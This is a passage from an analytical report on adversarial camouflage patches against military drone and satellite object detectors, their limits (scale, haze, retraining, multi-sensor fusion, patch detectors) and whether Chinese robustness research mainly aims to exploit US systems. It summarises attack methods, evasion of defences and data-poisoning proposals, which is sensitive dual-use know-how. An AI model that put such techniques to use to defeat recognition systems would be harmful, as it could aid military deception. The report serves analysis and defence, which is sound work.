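The printed pattern was weaker than the digital one but still worked against three detectors that were not used to design it. However, all three are closely related to the YOLO models that were used. DETR is a better test of transfer because it has a different architecture, but Yan and colleagues tested it only with the digital pattern. A patch of random noise lowered DETR's score to 51%, so the pattern's design accounts only for the further drop to 9%.

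The physical test used 355 frames, every fifth one from about a minute of video at 30 frames a second. A shirt filmed in a corridor fills far more of the picture than a vehicle seen from a high-flying drone. Yan and colleagues also tried the method on real cars, but they show only example pictures and give no success rate.

They also tested the patch against recent defences. PBCAT, a 2025 form of adversarial training designed for patches, raised Faster R-CNN's score from 15% to only 25%. FNS, which suppresses unusually strong signals inside the network, raised YOLOv3's score from 2% to 13%. The inventors of these defences might have got better results, but neither defence looks sufficient on its own.

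DETR, the newest of these detectors, dates from 2020. Neither Yan and colleagues nor the RAND team tested a vision-language model, which can describe a picture and answer questions about it. An army could use one to recheck pictures in which its detector found nothing. A patch computed only on detectors might not work on such a model, but an attacker could add a vision-language model to those used to compute the patch.

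### Too few pixels

For their field test, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler through high desert and dense vegetation while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). They had full access to three detectors when they computed the patches. In image files, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep, they disrupted detection at 100 feet (30 metres), where two of the detectors split the car into two objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

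The conditions put both the detectors and the patches at a disadvantage. None of the detectors had a category for jeeps, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often mistook the unpatched Jeep for a building. The patches had to work in surroundings unlike those in the pictures used to compute them.

The RAND team estimates that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft observe. This estimate looks too large, because the patch's effect depends on how many pixels cover it, and a reconnaissance camera has a much longer lens than an ordinary drone camera. If the drone's camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 80 degrees, each pixel covers 2.7 centimetres from 100 feet, and a patch one metre wide is about 38 pixels across. In a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels, a patch would need to be 11 metres wide to span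 as many, which is too wide for a vehicle but possible for a mat under an aircraft.

In later work by Long and colleagues, car-roof boards reportedly worked at up to 90 or 100 metres, about three times the distance in the RAND test.

A patch that works at one scale will rarely work at all of them, so a defender can run the software on enlarged and reduced copies of each picture, or use separate models for different scales. The attacker can respond by computing the pattern over a range of heights, as the Chinese study with the small DJI drone did.

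Video gives the defender many chances to detect a vehicle. The RAND team calculates that even a patch with a 99% success rate would fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, often enough for software to follow the vehicle. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but those frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works from one angle may work for hundreds of frames and then fail for hundreds as the drone turns.

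A Dutch test at TNO appears to contradict the finding about distance. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) used videos of nine military and civilian vehicles driving in circles. They computed a pattern on daytime infrared videos taken from 1,500 metres and tested it at seven other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. The mean average precision of YOLOv3 fell from 0.55 to 0.07, while random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The abstract gives a median loss of more than 95%, but the published figures for the seven distances have a median of 90%.

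The type of vehicle also mattered little. A pattern computed on only an infantry fighting vehicle and a sport utility vehicle cut the detector's score for the other seven vehicles by 97% on average in daytime infrared.

But this pattern was a faint digital layer that the attacker adds over the whole frame after the camera has recorded the scene. Unlike a printed patch, it doesn't shrink in the image as the vehicle moves away. To use it, an enemy would need the full model to compute the layer, and access to the camera or its data stream, for example during maintenance or a software update. Van Lier and colleagues consider this unlikely but potentially very damaging.

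The defence against it is largely ordinary computer security, which the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that an intruder who already has access will often find a conventional cyber attack on the AI more practical than a mathematical one.

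### Weather and wear

Mud, bleached ink and haze all reduce the contrast of a printed pattern, and the TNO test gives some idea of how much this matters. An overlay that changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels cut the detector's mean average precision to 0.03, from 0.59 without an attack. An overlay half as strong cut it only to 0.39. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, also found that a patch's effect depended strongly on its transparency.

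A standard formula shows how haze reduces the contrast $C_0$ of an object at distance $d$ when the visibility is $V$:

$$C = C_0\, e^{-3.9\, d/V}$$

When visibility is 10 kilometres, a pattern keeps 68% of its contrast at a distance of 1 kilometre and 14% at 5 kilometres. The vehicle loses contrast too, so bad weather also makes it harder to detect and may hide it without any pattern.

A designer can include haze and faded colours when simulating conditions, and a crew can wash or replace a panel. Neither the RAND test nor the TNO test measured how a printed patch holds up after weeks outdoors, and van Lier and colleagues note that their videos contained no rain or haze.

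### Retraining, and the tyres on Russian bombers

A defender that has pictures of a pattern can train its software to recognise vehicles that carry it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND demonstrated this with corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar beam back towards its source and appear as bright spots in radar images. Simulated reflectors one foot wide, placed on the centre of each vehicle, reduced a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on such images brought it back to 56%.

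The RAND team estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing the software takes hours. Noticing the attack may take much longer, because a hidden vehicle does not trigger an alarm. The attacker can also keep several patterns ready and change them before the defender finishes retraining.

Russia's war against Ukraine provides a real example of this race, though with tyres rather than computed patterns. Satellite images from 2023 showed tyres on top of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base. DroneXL (2024) reports up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95s at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle.

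Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tactic at a Washington think tank on 13 September 2024 (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). She said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* takes this as confirmation that Russia uses the tyres to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored images of the target. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles with infrared imaging sensors, and the land-attack version of its own Neptune missile reportedly has one too.

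Moore's main point was that retraining has to be fast. If an army needs six months to retrain its software to handle tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She therefore wanted soldiers near the front to be able to label new pictures and start the retraining themselves.

Her remarks are good evidence that a senior American official takes the method seriously, but she did not say that it had made any missile miss. An earlier report in The War Zone described the method's effectiveness as unknown. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* reports that Russia has not explained the tyres and that they did not help during Operation Spider's Web. In that attack, in June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks near the bases. The tyres may still work against missiles that find their targets by matching images.

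### Several sensors at once

A pattern printed for ordinary cameras does not hide a vehicle from radar, and it may do little in infrared. Van Lier and colleagues tested whether an overlay computed for one kind of image also works on another. The table shows how much of its mean average precision the detector lost.

| Overlay computed for | Visible light | Infrared, day | Infrared, night |
|---|---|---|---|
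| Visible light | 75% | 7% | 2% |
| Infrared, day | 29% | 97% | 39% |
| Infrared, night | 18% | 42% | 87% |

Each image type had its own trained detector, so part of the difference may come from the unfamiliar model rather than the sensor. The result is the same for an attacker, because a second sensor usually comes with its own software.

How much a second or third sensor helps depends on how the system combines them. Suppose a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar each find 90% of targets independently. If two of the three have to detect a target, the system finds 97%. If a camouflage pattern then hides every target from the camera, both of the other sensors have to detect it, and the rate falls to 81%. A system that accepts a report from any single sensor would still find 99%, but it would also pass on every sensor's false alarms.

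Zhang and colleagues warn against simple voting and cite the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but its software changed its classification of the woman at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time. The RAND team recommends that software keep a continuous record of each object, whatever its label. Without such a record, a camouflage pattern might defeat a tracking system just by making the label change repeatedly.

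Attackers can design patterns for two sensors, as Long and colleagues did for visible light and infrared, or combine a printed pattern with nets and jamming. They may also face only one sensor at a time. A radar satellite and a camera satellite may pass hours apart, and a cheap attack drone may carry only a camera.

### Human analysts, and software that looks for patches

Zhang and colleagues recommend that people monitor the software for signs of failure as well as checking what it reports. If a hidden vehicle appears in 50 pictures in which the software found nothing, and analysts look at a random 1% of all such pictures, they have a 39% chance of opening at least one of the 50. They would then probably notice a brightly coloured patch.

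Software can also search for the patches themselves. In-Q-Tel (IQT), a non-profit investment firm serving US intelligence agencies, pasted ten patches from two academic papers into 1,667 pieces of satellite images at random sizes and positions. It trained a detector on these pictures and tested it on another 1,029. The detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed patches and false alarms, was 0.999 out of 1, or about two errors for every 1,000 patches found.

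This is an easy test, because the detector had to find the same ten patterns it had seen in training. An opponent in a war would use new ones. False alarms could also be a bigger problem in practice, since most real pictures contain no patch. If the detector wrongly flagged one clean picture in 1,000, a search through 100,000 pictures would produce about 100 false alarms, alongside perhaps a handful of real patches.

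In the later study, Van Etten, who also wrote the IQT post, tested 24 patches on VisDrone, a collection of drone images that vary in viewing angle and object size. The patches were on average 24% easier to detect than the objects they were meant to hide, so an enemy could find the objects by looking for the patches.

The attacker can respond with muted patterns, such as those of Peng and colleagues. Laying printed patches on empty ground as well would be cheaper. The patch detector would then flag dozens of places, and analysts would have to examine them all.

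### Cheaper ways to hide, and where a pattern might still work

The RAND team bases its claim that simpler methods often work better partly on a test with recorded voices. Software identified the speaker in 82% of clips. A computed disturbance lowered this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a slightly reduced sampling rate to 32%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the computed disturbance had been designed to mislead transcription software rather than speaker recognition. The Russian tyres also support the claim, since using them requires no knowledge of the missile's software.

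Ordinary camouflage has limits too. Adhikari and colleagues point out that nets cannot quickly conceal large objects such as aircraft and buildings, and may leave a recognisable outline. A pattern that covers only part of an aircraft, or the ground around it, could be useful in such cases.

RAND's 2022 conclusion still holds for satellites and high-flying aircraft whose operators combine several sensors and update their software quickly. It is less convincing for a small drone that flies low, carries one ordinary camera and recognises targets with a detector derived from a public model. The printed patches from Yan and colleagues and from Long and colleagues worked in conditions closest to that case.

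## Is Chinese robustness research mainly meant for exploiting US systems?

Robustness research includes attacks as well as defences, because researchers have to know how a model fails before they can make it more reliable. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) counts both papers that create adversarial examples and papers that defend against them as robustness research. The same paper can therefore help the PLA protect its own software or mislead an opponent's.

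The strongest version of the claim is that Chinese researchers use protection mainly as a pretext for finding weaknesses in recognition models that the PLA can use against American forces. American authors have made parts of this claim. In Defense One, Graham and Singer write that Chinese tools for testing AI models are sold as defence but also sharpen the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. Fedasiuk (2021), in *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*, reports that many PLA projects explicitly aim to degrade systems central to American war plans. War on the Rocks' *Protecting American Investments in AI* predicts that Chinese and Russian intelligence services will probably use adversarial AI to corrupt American models or undermine confidence in them. But Graham, Singer and Fedasiuk do not claim that exploiting American systems is the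 main purpose of Chinese robustness research as a whole.

That broader claim depends on whether the researchers intend attack or protection, whether they have American systems in mind, and whether military aims drive the field in China. Each point needs its own evidence. A researcher may want to hide Chinese vehicles from any country's drones, and a paper that targets American software is weak evidence of the purpose of the many Chinese papers that don't.

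A PLA programme that set out to exploit US systems would strongly confirm the claim, as would tests of patterns on software from a captured American drone. Evidence that the PLA mostly uses the results to harden its own software would count heavily against it. No such evidence is public, and the PLA has not published official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. The published studies support only the narrower conclusion that some researchers at PLA and defence-industry institutes work on misleading enemy reconnaissance, and that the United States is the most likely opponent.

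### Attack or protection

Some researchers state a military purpose openly. The rocket academy's team wants to mislead AI reconnaissance to protect high-value targets. A camouflage pattern that does this both attacks the enemy's software and protects the vehicle underneath. We can infer little about the wider plan from it, because an army would want to hide its missile launchers whether it expected an air raid or was preparing an invasion.

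Russian trucks in Ukraine show how a protective measure can be directed at an American product. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes the vivid stripes that Russian forces began painting on military vehicles in 2026, as Ukraine increased its drone attacks on supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine's drones include the American-made Hornet, which can reportedly fly itself to a target after an operator selects it. Experts told RFE/RL that the stripes may confuse software that has never seen a truck painted this way. Russian forces would not need to study the Hornet's recognition model to cause that confusion, and their immediate aim is to protect the trucks.

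Some Chinese military researchers also work on defences. The rocket academy's team added patched pictures to its classifier's training data, though a new patch still defeated it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, cover both attacks and defences for software that recognises targets in radar images. Gao works at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The review presents adversarial attacks as a threat to the accuracy and robustness of such software, and compares three places to stop them:

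- Cleaning the input requires no change to the model, but makes it less accurate on ordinary images.
- Changing the model or its training works well against known attacks, but the training takes a long time.
- Checking the output leaves the model unchanged, but the check cannot recognise targets on its own.

A PLA university that uses radar recognition has an obvious reason to want these defences. The review is therefore evidence of a protective motive, but it does not rule out an offensive one, because it would also help anyone who wanted to deceive an opponent's radar.

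### Whose systems

The published attacks rarely involve American military software. Most of the camouflage studies use public models such as YOLO and ResNet. Gao and colleagues list similar models for radar, and nearly all the studies they cover on two-dimensional radar images use MSTAR, a public collection. Researchers working on radar profiles of aircraft used a Soviet airliner, a Soviet transport aircraft and a civilian Cessna. In most of the attacks Gao and colleagues list, the researchers had full access to the model, which they would not have with an American military model.

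Testing attacks on a public model such as YOLO doesn't rule out an interest in US systems, because an attacker who lacks the real model has to practise on a substitute. Lohn (2020) points out in *Hacking AI* that attackers can make educated guesses about the model in a spy drone, or break into the company that designs it. Developers often start from public data, which an attacker can study or even alter. An attack on YOLO could therefore be a first step towards attacking an American system derived from it, but a student could just as easily have chosen YOLO because it is convenient and well known. Tests designed to imitate American sensors and software would be better evidence of an American target than the choice of model is.

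American aircraft in a simulation are also ambiguous evidence, because both sides flew them in Chen's wargame.

Fedasiuk has better evidence that the PLA studies American systems, though mostly for other kinds of attack. Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET examined 21,000 equipment contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, of which nearly 350 involved AI. Dozens were for AI in electronic warfare, including radar jamming that adapts to its target and "vulnerability fuzzing", which feeds software many unusual inputs to find faults. Research papers and textbooks from Chinese defence universities also discuss using machine learning against two American drone-swarm projects, Locust and Gremlins. PLA officers often write that American forces are vulnerable to data poisoning. These sources show that the PLA plans against the United States, but they are about jamming,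 hacking and swarms, and do not show why a university team computed a patch for YOLO.

The clearest published Chinese attack on a specific American AI product comes from a civilian company. According to Lohn, Tencent demonstrated three attacks on Tesla cars in 2019, two of them on machine-learning components. In one, a small sticker on the road made a car swerve. Tencent released a video of the attacks, which suggests that it did not intend them as weapons, since the video warned Tesla and gave it a chance to fix the weakness.

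### The wider Chinese field

Toner and Acharya grouped research papers by their citations and found three clusters with a large amount of robustness work, about 6,150 papers in all. The largest, with 4,406, dealt almost exclusively with creating adversarial examples and defending against them. American and Chinese output both grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. These counts are by country and subject, and do not show how many papers had a military purpose.

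Chinese researchers showed much less interest in interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, than in robustness. Robustness research could serve the military by producing usable attacks, but interpretability research could serve it too, since Chinese defence experts describe poor explainability as one of the main obstacles to military AI. If military needs drove the whole field, one would expect more work on interpretability.

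China's large output in adversarial AI is not a sign of military intent either. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) compares countries by their share of high-impact research. Its *AUKUS relevant technologies top 10 country snapshot* (2023) ranked Australia, Britain and the United States together first in adversarial AI. A year later they were "on par with China", according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*. ASPI's latest figures, described in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, put China first in 69 of 74 technologies. A country that publishes this much in almost every field would probably publish a lot on adversarial examples even if its armed forces had no interest in them.

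Much of the Chinese work also has civilian uses, such as watermarking images or making self-driving cars safer. Zhang Tong reported in the South China Morning Post on a Chinese team that proposed a defence against data poisoning. However, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* cites a Georgetown count in which safety made up 1% of Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2021, compared with 5% of American ones. The low Chinese share could mean that protection has a low priority, but it is also no evidence of a large military effort presented as safety research.

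A paper's civilian origin explains why its authors did the work, but PLA researchers can still use the result. They can read a civilian paper on self-driving cars as easily as anyone else.

### What Chinese defence experts worry about

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a review for CSET, shows that Chinese defence experts have protective reasons to study robustness. Bresnick searched CNKI, a large database of Chinese journals, for articles published between 2020 and 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". Bresnick read the 130 articles relevant to military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it.

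PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 articles, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities without PLA ties wrote 12. Most of the other 11 listed no affiliation. Bresnick recorded the problems each article described and any remedies it proposed.

Most of the experts believed that the United States was ahead in military AI, and many doubted that current systems were reliable enough for war. Some warned that adversarial examples can deceive neural networks, especially those trained on too little data. Others feared that an enemy could contaminate training data, or that camouflage and false targets could deceive Chinese sensors. Data from a real battle might not solve the problem, because an enemy's deception makes such data hard to label correctly.

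The experts were also dissatisfied with testing. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and the PLA lacks common standards for them. Some experts wanted standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles. Others wanted manufacturers and users to test each part separately before linking them, since a drone that works alone may still fail in a swarm. If the PLA followed this advice, it would need researchers who can produce adversarial examples, because testing whether a system can be deceived requires someone to try to deceive it.

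The review's design limits what these findings show. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they were bound to contain concerns. Their share of the 130 relevant articles, 45%, is more informative. Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, because open criticism of the PLA can damage an author's career. This is reasonable, but it means a call for better test data counts as a concern even if the author describes no failure.

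The search terms would also have missed many technical papers on adversarial patches, because their titles mention detectors and remote sensing more often than weapons. The review therefore cannot show what share of Chinese robustness research is defensive. Bresnick adds that even PLA authors may not know about the latest secret work, and that censorship may have removed some views from the journals.

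Still, the articles were written for other Chinese specialists, so their authors had little reason to invent weaknesses for a foreign audience. RAND later surveyed PLA journals and found many of the same worries. This evidence makes it hard to believe that protecting Chinese systems is only a pretext, though a researcher who knows how easily Chinese software fails also has reason to expect American software to fail as easily.

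### American counterparts

American military institutions do much the same work. Chakraborty and De la Torre (2026), whose group includes researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, propose a framework for camouflage attacks on vehicle detectors. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021) responds to a request to a US defence information centre for ways to defeat an adversary's AI target recognition. *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a master's paper from the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, compares adversarial examples with data poisoning as forms of military deception and tests both on simulated data. In 2022 the U.S. Naval Institute published an article urging the Navy to learn to hide from Chinese recognition algorithms.

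Some American authors propose attacks on Chinese AI. Fedasiuk recommends more "adversarial AI research that exploits Chinese system vulnerabilities", alongside work to make American systems more robust. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI may be the most important AI battlefront* calls for a strategy with both offensive and defensive parts. In C4ISRNET, Chuck de Caro suggests giving American weapons misleading names so that Chinese language models return masses of irrelevant material. He also raises the possibility of killing the developers of AI that threatens a country's existence.

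Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute article in a personal capacity, sets out the most detailed plan for poisoning an adversary's training data. The operation could begin in peacetime, after approval by the president and notice to Congress. The most effective and riskiest method would be to recruit an engineer inside the adversary's AI programme. Small distortions added over a long time would be harder to detect than a sudden change. Conti's example is a drone that misidentifies American vehicles, and Chinese camouflage researchers want to achieve the same effect in reverse. Conti's statement that China and Russia are developing defences such as adversarial training does not fit the idea that Chinese robustness research is mainly for attack, but the article names no Chinese project.

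Lohn is more cautious about American attacks on enemy AI. They could make enemy weapons choose the wrong targets, but the United States has the most to lose if attacking AI becomes accepted. Restraint might also help the government recruit AI researchers who dislike military work.

Like the articles in *PLA Daily*, such papers and proposals do not show the main purpose of a country's research. The comparison also does not show that either country's intentions are harmless, since both armed forces may be looking for attacks.

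The United States has well-known public programmes to defend AI against attack. Defense One names GARD, which the military research agency DARPA set up to make AI more robust, and TrojAI, an intelligence-research programme for detecting backdoors. Federal News Network describes Army-funded work at Duke University on software that searches for a backdoor's hidden trigger. The software has to work out what the trigger looks like, where the attacker put it, and which category of image it affects.

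Fedasiuk found nothing similar on the Chinese side. None of the roughly 350 AI contracts was mainly for secure datasets or resilient networks. If 1% of all such contracts had been for this purpose, a random sample of 350 would have contained none only about 3% of the time:

$$0.99^{350} \approx 0.03$$

This is the best evidence that the PLA neglects protection. But Fedasiuk treats the gap as a Chinese weakness rather than a sign of offensive intent. The collection also contains only public equipment contracts from one year, and armed forces often support research through grants or their own institutes. For example, China's National Natural Science Foundation funded the review by Gao and colleagues, so a search of equipment contracts would not have found it.

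### Why attacks fill the open literature

Gao and colleagues' tables list 18 studies of attacks on radar recognition and nine of defences, with one study in both groups. There are reasons to expect more studies of attacks than of defences in any country, so the difference may not reflect a preference for attack.

Attacks are usually easier to produce than defenses. Lohn's team made an image classifier label a university building a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. They made many versions in one afternoon on a free online graphics processor, each with no more than 20 lines of code and about a second of computing time. They had a copy of the model, so attacking unknown military software would be much harder, but an academic paper on attacks does not have to do that.

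A defence has to withstand attacks that its inventor did not choose. One of the radar defences that Gao and colleagues list was tested against seven different attacks, whereas an attacker can publish after defeating a single model. Lohn compares this research to Whack-a-Mole because researchers keep defeating new defences with new attacks, so one defence can lead to several attack papers. RAND adds that the literature favours new attacks and neglects whether they are feasible in practice. Neither Lohn nor RAND counts papers by country, so they explain why attacks might predominate everywhere but do not prove that they do.

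Secrecy also makes the published record misleading. Suppose two PLA institutes each publish 20 attacks on public models and keep the rest of their work secret. The first has secretly carried out 18 attacks on American software and two studies on protecting the PLA's own systems, while the second has carried out two such attacks and 18 such studies. Their public records would be the same, although their priorities are almost opposite.

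The most useful studies of both kinds are probably secret. An army would hide a pattern that could defeat an American system, and it would be just as reluctant to publish details of how its own target recognition fails and how it fixed those failures.
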